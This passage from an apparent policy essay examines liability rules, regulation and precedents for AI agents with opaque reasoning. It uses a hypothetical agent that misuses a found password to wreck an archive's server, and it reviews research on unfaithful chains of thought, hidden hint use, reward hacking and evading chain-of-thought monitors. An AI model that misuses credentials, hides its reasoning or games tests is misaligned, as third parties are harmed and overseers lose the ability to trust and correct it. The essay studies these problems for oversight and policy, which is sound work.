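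This theory easily covers deleted files, but a developer that builds a model with latent reasoning hasn't destroyed anything. A court would have to hold that the choice of architecture wrongfully deprived future victims of evidence, which presupposes a duty to build systems that leave a record. Without that duty, a developer could comply by storing whatever its model writes, even if the model writes very little. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring records good enough for an investigator to work out why an agent took a damaging action.

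American states have not gone nearly this far. Their AI laws require developers to report safety incidents, but LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. According to an explainer from the Institute for Law & AI, an incident report under California's SB 53 must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer need not attach logs. The explainer concludes that the Hugging Face break-in probably fell below the threshold for a mandatory report.

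### The readable model as the safer alternative

Where product law requires a claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, the archive could point to a model with readable reasoning and a monitor. The archive would have to prove that such a model was feasible when the developer sold the agent and would have done the surveying firm's work about as well, and that the monitor would have stopped the installation in time. If the archive wins, the developer owes it damages and can expect similar claims from other victims, because every copy of the agent has the same design.

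An expert witness could cite the industry's own research as evidence that a monitor would have helped. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. To show feasibility, the archive might point to the developer's previous model, as a claimant against OpenAI could point to Astra's predecessors.

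The developer would answer that the older model was less capable. Courts have accepted similar arguments. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a federal appeals court refused to call a Volkswagen van defective for protecting its occupants less well than an ordinary car, and compared it with other vans instead. A court might likewise compare a frontier agent only with other frontier agents. The claim would then depend on at least one company still selling a readable model that can compete with the best.

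Oddly, when applied to the server, this tool also makes it easier for the archive to make a case against the developer of a readable agent that nobody monitored than against the developer of an unreadable one. The archive must prove what a different model would have written if the agent was unreadable, but if the agent was readable, it only has to propose the same agent with a monitor switched on. The sentence about the password shows what that monitor would have seen. If the developer did run a monitor, it had already adopted the alternative the archive proposes, and the archive must find some other fault.

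Design claims therefore favour a readable model with a working monitor, but developers may face more liability for a readable model that lacks a working monitor than for an unreadable model. A court could reduce this imbalance by presuming that a readable model would have prevented the damage, unless the developer of the unreadable model proves otherwise.

### Strict liability

Under the simplest form of strict liability, the archive would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. It would only have to show that the agent ruined the server, and the developer would pay.

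Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has long argued for making AI developers strictly liable. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) explains that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties with no say bear most of the risk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) considers liability's main advantage to be that it tackles this problem directly. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) called for changes that would hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. By then, the White House wanted lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but experts warned that US law might not cover rogue agents, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

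American courts make companies pay for damage caused by abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting rock with explosives, however careful the companies were. Weil discusses applying this doctrine to AI in *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. This would extend the doctrine considerably, because courts usually exclude activities in common use, and many offices now use AI agents.

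One advantage of strict liability is that courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a new industry. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, who considers it premature to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI are still forming. That objection applies to negligence claims, but much less to strict liability, under which the developer's care is irrelevant.

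Plain strict liability penalizes accidents rather than opacity. If the average harm from an accident is H, and the chance of an accident is p_r with a readable agent and p_u with an unreadable one, then readability reduces the developer's expected liability by (p_u − p_r) × H. If monitoring prevents no accidents, the two chances are equal and the reduction is zero.

Suppose 100 archives suffer the same accident, each losing $2 million. In 60 cases the agent knowingly misused the password, and in 40 it innocently misread the page. If the agents are readable, the courts can use their traces to decide every case correctly. If they are unreadable, the archives can prove misuse in only 25 cases under ordinary rules, and the developer can rebut a presumption of malfunction in only 10. The last column of the table assumes that a monitor reads the traces and stops half of the 60 misuses in time.

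| Rule | Unreadable agent | Readable agent, no monitor | Readable agent with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof of fault or defect | $50 million | $120 million | $60 million |
| Presumption of malfunction | $180 million | $120 million | $60 million |
| Strict liability | $200 million | $200 million | $140 million |

Under ordinary rules, the unreadable agent costs its developer the least, even though the monitor would have prevented 30 accidents. That would change only if the archives could prove more than 30 of their cases involving that agent. The presumption makes the unreadable agent the most expensive of the three, but partly by charging the developer $60 million for innocent mistakes. Under strict liability, the two unmonitored agents cost the same, and the monitored agent costs $60 million less only because it causes fewer accidents.

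Monitoring probably prevents some harm. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it can cause harm. Strict liability would therefore somewhat favour readable designs, but a developer could reduce its liability just as much by keeping an unreadable agent away from passwords and firmware. Strict liability also works only if victims learn whose agent harmed them. Outside researchers worked out only months later that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems in May.

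Bathaee opposed strict liability for opaque AI because a developer that can't foresee what its system will do can't take the precautions the rule is meant to encourage. That seems too pessimistic, because even a developer with no idea how an agent will fail can limit its access, sell fewer copies or switch to a design it understands better. If unpredictable systems cost more to insure, developers also have a reason to make them predictable.

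Some disasters would be too large for anyone to pay for. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction, the collapse of the legal system, and an accident that kills a million people, which no plausible insurance policy could cover. Weil proposes charging developers for these risks through punitive damages in smaller cases. For example, if an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 million. If it also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident of a related kind, a court would have to add $1 billion to the award for that accident to make the developer bear the larger risk.

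For the server, this would mean punitive damages of 500 times the archive's loss, based on probabilities that nobody can measure well. Such an award would also face a constitutional obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process.

Weil also recognises that liability is a poor tool for providing public goods, which benefit people who do not pay for them. Research on keeping models monitorable is probably a public good. A company that found a cheap way to keep reasoning readable would reduce its own liability, but its rivals could copy the method, so strict liability alone would encourage too little of this research.

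### A standard that varies with transparency

Bathaee proposed varying what a claimant must prove. If a person makes the decisions and AI only assists, the ordinary tests of intent and causation would mostly still work. If a system acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it is, what constraints its creators or users placed on it, and how closely they monitored it.

The archive would still have to prove its case, but it would have less to prove if the agent was more opaque and less supervised. If the developer let an unreadable agent use any password it found, without supervision, the archive might only have to show that the developer took that risk. If the agent was readable and closely supervised, the archive would have to identify a specific failure. The developer of the unreadable agent would mainly lose the argument that it could not have foreseen the damage.

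Under this scale, readable reasoning counts in a developer's favour, but so do other precautions. A developer could keep an opaque model and confine it to a sealed environment with no access to other people's servers. For many tasks that would be at least as safe as monitoring the model's reasoning, and a rule that required readable reasoning anyway would be wasteful. But if most developers found confinement cheaper, readable reasoning could disappear even though the scale was working as Bathaee intended.

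Developers would also find it hard to predict where a court would place an architecture on a sliding scale. They choose the architecture before training, and a court might not rule on it until years later. Knowing its opaque serial depth would give them some warning, but they still wouldn't know how a jury would weigh the constraints and the monitoring.

### Conditions on release and government purchase

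A government can also act before any accident by refusing to allow or buy a system that does not meet a standard. The developer then has to prove that its system is monitorable or lose sales, and no victim needs to come forward. If the surveying firm had been a public agency with such a rule, it could not have bought an unreadable agent, and it might have accepted a readable one only with a monitor that could block the installation.

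Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes a 2024 AI policy roadmap in which a bipartisan group of US senators suggested that opacity may be unacceptable where US law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system operates. The newsletter opens with a passage from the *Tao-te ching* warning that meticulous government scrutiny makes people devious. Developers might likewise learn to pass inspections without making their systems easier to monitor.

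In a related proposal, O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions, even when ordered to take them. In the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues discuss requiring this design in certain deployments. A regulator could test part of this by giving an agent illegal orders and counting its refusals. It would be harder to test whether the agent recognises a break-in that nobody ordered, as at the archive, and readable reasoning would help with that.

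Purchasing rules can change how companies design their products. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use modules validated under the FIPS 140 standard, so companies that want government customers build and test their products to meet it. AI has no comparable standard for monitorability yet. To write one, regulators would need evidence of how monitorability varies with architecture and training method, which Redwood Research has asked companies to share.

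Buyers have less power over frontier AI than the cryptography example suggests. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1, so these contracts brought in almost no direct revenue, though the companies clearly valued the foothold. A licence covering all sales would have far more force, but Bathaee's objections to transparency regulation apply to it most directly. He argued that detailed rules would keep out startups by making them pay for compliance and limiting new designs. He compared this with banking, where a newcomer may need more than a year and permission from at least two regulators.

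Bathaee also warned that a transparency requirement could become a ban if some kinds of AI cannot be made transparent. That concern is weaker now than it was in 2018 because developers have since sold capable models that write out much of their reasoning, so a regulator could demand something that already exists. The burden on startups remains a fair objection, but lawmakers could exempt small developers, as several existing AI laws do.

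### Safe harbours for monitorable systems

A safe harbour would protect a developer from some claims if it could prove that its system met a published monitorability standard before the accident. The archive might then have to prove gross negligence or accept a cap on its damages. A developer with an unreadable agent wouldn't get this protection, but would face no added penalty.

Since 2018, Ohio law has given companies a defence against claims that poor security caused a data breach if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. A similar defence for AI could require readable reasoning, stored traces and a monitor that passes regular tests.

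A safe harbour could also protect developers that investigate their own monitors' alerts, since records of those investigations can become damaging evidence in court. Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can share analyses of medical errors with specialist safety organisations, and those analyses generally can't be used in lawsuits. The patient's original medical record stays available. An AI law could likewise protect a developer's later analysis of the server accident while still giving the archive the agent's original trace.

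Under this safe harbour, the archive might have to bear most of the $2 million if the monitor met the standard but missed the installation. Lawmakers could reduce that unfairness by making insurance or a compensation fund a condition of the protection.

A safe harbour is also worth little to a developer that already wins most of its cases. In the table, an unreadable agent costs $50 million under ordinary rules, so a developer that switched to a monitored agent would save at most that much, even with complete immunity. Under strict liability, it would save up to $200 million. Safe harbours therefore work best alongside a stricter rule for everyone else. *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares several approaches to harm by autonomous AI and calls for more research on combining them.

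### Is opacity the right target?

Some critics think rules like these take developers' claims of opacity too seriously. In *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argued that no software system is wholly inscrutable. People can understand a system through its design, purpose, inputs, outputs and outcomes, and its creators can explain why they built it and why they judged it fit for some use. Kroll attributed much of the opacity around software to the power of the organisations that run it, and urged policymakers not to accept that some systems are unavoidably inscrutable.

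The archive could use this argument to ask why the developer let the agent use passwords it found online, whether anyone had tested what the agent would do with one, and why it could install firmware without approval. The answers might prove negligence even if nobody learns what the agent was thinking. A court that relied on a presumption because the agent's reasoning was opaque might never ask these questions.

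But a court can apply the presumption without believing that opacity was unavoidable. Hiller and Sewell object to "self-designed opacity", much as Kroll does, and their rule would discourage developers from using inscrutability as an excuse. Kroll's argument is a stronger objection to defences that excuse a developer because nobody could have understood its system. It is also less reassuring about agents than about the software he had in mind, because tests and past outcomes show how an agent has behaved, but an agent that works on other people's computers keeps meeting situations that nobody has tested.

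Another criticism is that understanding how a system works is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it safely. Proponents of this view use the term "open-box fallacy" for the belief that evidence about a system's inner mechanism should decide whether anyone may deploy it. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof, a simple program can check every step, so the system's reasons for writing it don't matter. And a perfectly legible agent can still ruin a server if it has an administrator's password and no supervision. Evidence about mechanisms helps explain a system and can reveal failures that ordinary tests miss, but permission to use the system should also depend on the task's limits, the monitoring in place and who will answer for mistakes.

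This is a strong argument against requiring every AI product to be readable. It is much weaker against the rules on presumptions and missing records, which use a system's reasons to decide who pays after an accident but don't restrict deployment. Reading a CoT is also easier than understanding a mechanism, since a monitor can catch a plan to misuse a password without anyone knowing how the model's layers produced it. The argument does suggest a limit on conditions for release. A regulator could waive them where someone can check a system's output before relying on it, and keep them for agents like the one at the archive, whose mistakes do damage before anyone can check.

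## What did earlier rules on explanation do to design?

Nobody has yet tried most of these penalties on a frontier AI developer, but lawmakers have required reasons for automated decisions since the 1970s. Some of those rules led companies to change their systems, while others mostly produced letters, notices and audit reports and left the systems unchanged.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Since 1976, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled people to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't just say that the applicant missed the passing score. It must name the main factors it actually scored, but it doesn't have to explain why those factors count against people.

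How hard it is to identify the reasons for a denial depends on the model. A traditional scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose an applicant gets 170 points and needs 200. Compared with a typical borrower who just passes, she scores 25 points lower on missed payments and 12 lower on card balances, but 7 higher on time in her job. Missed payments and card balances are therefore the reasons for the denial. If the effect of a missed payment depended on her card balances, the lender would need a method to divide the lost points between the two, and different methods can give different reasons.

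Some companies changed their models to avoid this problem. The credit bureau Equifax patented a way of adjusting a neural network until each input can push the estimated risk in only one direction. More missed payments, for example, can never make an applicant look safer. The patent describes using the adjusted network both to estimate risk and to generate the reasons that lenders must send applicants. This is good evidence that the duty to explain affected at least one design.

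It is weaker evidence about lenders in general. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, sold its first scorecards in 1958, so the law did not create the simple design, though it may have helped to preserve it. The law also did not stop lenders from using complex models. The online lender Upstart, for example, has used models with more than 1,000 variables. Such a lender can calculate reasons afterwards with a separate method, which might not describe the model accurately.

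In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. It added in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) that they could not tick the nearest item on the government's sample form if that was not the real reason. The bureau's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that it withdrew several items on AI and refusal notices together. The act and the regulation still require reasons, but lenders no longer have the bureau's warning about complex models.

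Under 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, examiners also expected banks to have someone other than a model's builders check that its design made sense. That probably discouraged models that a bank's own reviewers could not follow, although the guidance never banned them. Regulators replaced it in April 2026 with the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that they also rescinded 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. It still covers conventional AI models, so an ordinary scorecard at a large bank falls within it, but it excludes generative and agentic AI, such as an agent that reads loan applications. The regulators called generative and agentic AI "novel and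 rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

Credit is an easier case than frontier AI because a credit model turns a known list of inputs into one number, and a list of the most important inputs is a usable reason for that number. A similar list for the agent that ruined the archive's server might show that the maintenance page strongly influenced the agent, but it would not show whether the agent understood that the page was for staff.

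### Germany's new credit score

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years this right did little to change SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, which holds data on about 68 million people. *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (Blasek, 2025) explains that SCHUFA told consumers it used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, but not which facts it used or how it weighted them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2014 that the formula was a trade secret. A rejected applicant could also be sent back and forth, because the lender said the score came from SCHUFA and SCHUFA said the lender had made the decision.

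The EU's Court of Justice ended that arrangement in December 2023, when it held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on its score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the court decided what the agency has to explain. The case came from a woman whose phone company would not extend a contract because an automated check found her score too low for a payment of €10 a month, as Langenbucher and Bauer recount in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*. The agency had to describe its procedure so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. The agency did not have to hand over its algorithm, and a formula alone would not have met the requirement. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information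 to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

A court in Wiesbaden applied this ruling to SCHUFA. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the court rejected the general description that the state's data protection commissioner had accepted in 2020.

SCHUFA has since changed the score itself. Huertas describes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* how the company replaced about 250 criteria with 12 in March 2026, and its six industry scores with one. Consumers can now add up their own points. For example, having no payment problems earns 264 points toward a maximum total of 999.

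This required substantial changes to the model. In the old version, the effect of a new credit card depended on six interacting factors. Before the launch, heise online's *NextGen Scoring* reported that SCHUFA planned to remove such interactions as far as possible and keep logistic regression. SCHUFA's chief executive ruled out complex AI because it would be harder to explain. The company also gave up some accuracy. A manager said that newer data alone would have improved the score significantly, but that dropping variables people found hard to understand cancelled out the gain.

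It is less clear how much of this the law caused. SCHUFA calls its reform voluntary and dates it to 2022, before either EU ruling, and Blasek says a 2018 report by a government advisory council inspired it. But the Wiesbaden court had already referred its questions to the EU court in October 2021, and Huertas notes that commentators thought greater transparency was effectively unavoidable after the rulings. Legal pressure was probably one of several causes. Even so, this is the clearest case of a company simplifying a major automated system while courts were demanding explanations of it.

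The change is also incomplete. By March 2026 about a quarter of the firms that used the industry scores had switched, and the old scores will remain available until the end of 2028. SCHUFA's list of current scoring methods also includes gradient tree boosting, which combines many small decision trees and is much harder to follow.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, collects complaints about the new score from people who asked about their results and received only general replies. One man had €300,000 readily available, no debts and a score of 695. These selected cases don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that people can follow the arithmetic and still not see why moving house or changing banks should lower their scores. Blasek wonders whether consumers have simply moved from one black box to the next. A German provision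 on scoring that took effect in November 2026 sets more detailed transparency requirements, but it is too recent to have had measurable effects.

SCHUFA could replace a complicated formula with a table of points because its product is a single number, and banks that want more precision can add their own data. Nobody knows how to rewrite a frontier model as a table. The closer parallel is that SCHUFA gave up an improvement it had not yet sold. A developer that kept readable reasoning and declined a more capable opaque architecture would be doing much the same, except that its rivals would adopt the architecture.

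### A secret score for Houston's teachers

The school district in Houston, Texas, used a system called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could end a teacher's employment partly because of a low score. The software company SAS kept the calculations secret, so teachers could not check their scores. Mistakes were also hard to correct, because recalculating one teacher's score could change the scores of others.

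The teachers' union sued. In 2017 a federal judge allowed its main claim to go to trial because the district may have violated the teachers' constitutional right to due process by giving them no meaningful way to challenge a score. The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

The district had already stopped using EVAAS, although the case is often described as a victory over a secret algorithm. Its board failed to renew SAS's contract in 2016 after a tied vote. The lawsuit limited how the district could use any similar system in future. SAS did not have to redesign EVAAS and kept selling it elsewhere.

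The case has limited force for AI developers. The constitutional right applies to public bodies, so a private company that dismissed someone over an AI system's score would not face the same claim. SAS also knew how its formula worked but kept it secret, so a court could make disclosure a condition of using EVAAS. If nobody could explain how a model reached its scores, a public body would have to stop using it for such decisions, but that might matter to the developer only if public bodies were important customers.

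### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, or gives them high scores. It measures outcomes, so an employer can comply without knowing why the tool ranks one applicant above another.

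Few employers published audit reports or the notices that tell applicants about a tool. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for over a year and found 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

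Wright and colleagues do not call the missing audits violations, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. An employer can also avoid coverage without changing the software, by telling its recruiters to give the score slightly less weight. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

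Publishing an audit could also be riskier than withholding it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. A poor published result could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case worth more than that. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published results fit this pattern, since only 9 of 386 ratios in the 2024 study fell below 0.8, the usual warning level for discrimination. But Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one such ratio in 53% of the audits they collected, so some employers did publish unflattering figures.

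The audits were often poor. Some relied on applicant scores that the auditor had generated with a random-number function, and such scores cannot show how a tool treats real people. Readers often could not tell whether an audit included any data from the employer that posted it.

Neither study found a vendor that had redesigned a tool because of the law, though neither was designed to detect this. The closest example of a change in practice was a company that had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

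Enforcement was weak as well. State auditors called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city agency now has more money and staff, and WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), expects it to enforce its rules more aggressively in general.

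Local Law 144 applies to the employers that lease the software, not the vendors that build it. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act place duties directly on frontier developers, so they are better targeted for changing design. But they share the problem that companies judge for themselves whether the rules apply, as the unreported RubyGems incident showed.

### Catalytic converters and defeat devices

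US car-emission law, though unrelated to explanations, is a standard example of "technology-forcing" law, which sets a target that industry cannot yet meet. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by the 1975 model year, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. A manufacturer needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a model, and selling without one could bring a $10,000 penalty per car.

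Carmakers said they could not meet the 1975 emission limits in time, and General Motors warned that it might have to stop production. In 1973 the EPA gave them another year but imposed interim limits strict enough that most 1975 models had catalytic converters, which use metals such as platinum to help turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the EPA also required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. Honda met the original 1975 limits with a different engine and no converter. It could do so because Congress had limited emissions without prescribing a device.

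The cars changed physically and their exhaust became much cleaner. But the EPA tested them in laboratories, on a driving pattern known in advance, and some manufacturers designed for the test. In 1998, seven makers of diesel truck engines agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over what regulators call defeat devices, in this case software that saved fuel on the motorway by letting nitrogen oxide emissions rise.

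Volkswagen's case was the most notorious. Its diesel cars used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect laboratory tests, and ran their full emission controls only during those tests. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two of its models on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

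### Why the car rules went further

Emission limits applied to quantities that instruments could measure consistently, such as grams of carbon monoxide. A monitorability score depends on the tasks in the test and on the model that reads the CoT, so a developer might raise its score just by using a better monitor. Opaque serial depth is closer to a physical measurement, but limiting it would be a bit like limiting engine size instead of emissions, since a model below the limit could still write a misleading CoT. SCHUFA changed its score without any numerical target, so a court's judgment that an explanation is inadequate can sometimes change a design too. That is easier with one company and one product than with a new frontier model every few months.

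The technology also has to exist, or be close. AI regulators are better placed than Congress was in 1970, since readable models are already on sale. However, developers cannot add readability to a finished model the way car manufacturers could attach a converter to an exhaust pipe. Credit scoring may be the better guide, because the duty to give reasons seems to have worked mainly by making it more attractive for lenders to keep or adapt a design they already understood.

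Volkswagen's cars passed every official test for years, so a test that the developer can predict is not enough. The nearest equivalent to testing a car on ordinary roads would be for an outside auditor to pick CoTs at random from a model's everyday work and compare them with what the model did. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their defeat device deliberately, but a model might learn during training to behave differently when it recognises a test. A regulator would then find no engineer who intended the deception and no line of code that proves it.

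Volkswagen stopped denying the problem when it was about to lose sales for lack of an EPA certificate. New York's employers faced only a modest fine that the city rarely tried to impose, and publishing a bad audit could cost them more. Most American AI laws are closer to New York's hiring rule, because their fines are small for a frontier developer. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would be closer to the EPA's certificate.

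Even the successful rule was slow to take effect. New cars did not have to meet the original carbon monoxide limit until 1981, six years late, and by then Congress had weakened the limit for nitrogen oxides. The target was still relevant after the delay because cars still burned petrol and emitted the same gases. Language models have gone from writing short answers to writing long CoTs, and then to writing down less of their reasoning, in much less than six years.

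## Does written reasoning show what a model is doing?

A rule that favours readable reasoning is useful only if the reasoning is informative. In the archive's lawsuit, the sentence "This page is for technicians, but the password works" helps the court only if agents that knowingly misuse a password tend to write something like it, and agents that misread the page don't. Researchers have studied such questions since 2023. Their apparently contradictory results depend on how much the model needed to write in order to do what it did.

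### Planting a hint

Experimenters usually test faithfulness by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful CoT should mention the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would mention influences planted in their prompts. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the correct option in every worked example was (A). When the planted influence pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy across 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models gave other reasons for their wrong answers. One question asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from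 outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence about sport. A model steered toward "implausible" explained that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf. The team read 426 explanations of biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias.

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the CoT short, inserted a mistake or reworded it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after losing half its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that half. The answer often changed on algebra word problems but hardly ever on easy science questions. On most tasks, larger models depended on their CoT less.

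Both papers studied models that wrote out their reasoning because a prompt told them to. Reasoning models are trained to use a CoT to reach correct answers, which might have made the text more faithful. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer buried in the question's metadata, and a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. They counted only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and corrected for switches expected by chance.

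Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the hint about unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Both models mentioned hints less often on a harder set of questions. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought averaged about 2,060 tokens, against 1,440 for its faithful ones, so it wasn't leaving out the hint to save space. In another experiment, the team trained a model in settings where following a planted hint always earned the reward. The model learned to exploit the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

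Newer tests use more realistic influences. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI paper, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave models anonymised patient records and asked for a diagnosis, with or without the patient's own view of what was wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same test on a much stronger model. The patient's view shifted Astra's diagnoses, but the model's CoT gave what looked like an independent reason for them. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's view more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

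Some recent evidence is more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) evaluated 18 frontier models and found that a model's explanations help people predict its behaviour. An explanation can help with prediction even if it leaves out something that influenced the answer.

Researchers disagree partly because they test for different failures. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that no single test is enough. A model may invent reasons for an answer it has already reached, which researchers can expose by planting hints. It may need to write while computing something the words don't describe, which researchers look for by cutting or altering the text. It may also encode information in its exact choice of words, in which case rewording the chain of thought should make its answers worse.

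Hint tests also can't show which individual answers a hint caused, a limitation that matters more in court than in a laboratory. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses at random among four options, so it picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without a hint. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks that answer 85% of the time. The experimenter sees only the rise from 25% to 85%, which proves that the hint caused at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71%. The true share is 80 in 85, but the experimenter can't observe that. An expert for the archive might likewise prove that a certain wording on a web page makes agents use passwords more often, without proving that the wording made the agent use one on the day the server failed.

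### Reasoning a model cannot do without

Supporters of monitoring can accept nearly all of this. They reply that an overseer needs to see the reasoning a model required to do something difficult and dangerous, not every influence on its answer.

Using a hint takes almost no work, because the model only has to pick D. Smuggling data out of a company without setting off an alarm might take hundreds of steps, probably more than the model could work through without writing some of them down. Korbak and colleagues gave two arguments for monitoring, and this one, that models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, is the stronger.

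Experiments have supported the argument so far. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes a CoT that rationalises an answer from one that the model uses to compute it. Emmons and colleagues made harmful tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, and the models they tested then struggled to hide the harmful part from a monitor without substantial help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints that were hard to decipher. When a model had to reason about a hint to use it, its CoT almost always showed that it had used the hint.

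However, an agent's need to reason in writing guarantees only that some of its work will appear in the CoT, not that its purpose will. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares the CoT to a notebook kept by someone plotting a revolution, who knows that the secret police will read it but can still use it for train times and the price of eggs. Similarly, an agent stealing data may need to write down file sizes and transfer speeds, but an honest backup job needs those too.

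The argument also suits safety teams better than courts, because safety teams worry most about long, elaborate plots, while a lawsuit is often about one decision that took very little thought. The archive's agent found a password and used it. The pump agent changed one expected value in a test. A capable model could do either without writing down a reason, and any reason it did give might be a rationalisation. Discrimination claims are harder still, because an applicant's race could lower a hiring score much as a hint shifts an answer, and models tend not to mention hints.

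### How OpenAI measures monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* tests monitorability rather than faithfulness. Its suite contains 13 evaluations of three types:

- Intervention tests are the hint experiments described above, in which the monitor has to detect that the planted influence changed the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few known solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three ways to work this out, and if the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of them in the CoT.
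- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that researchers can verify independently. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should notice.

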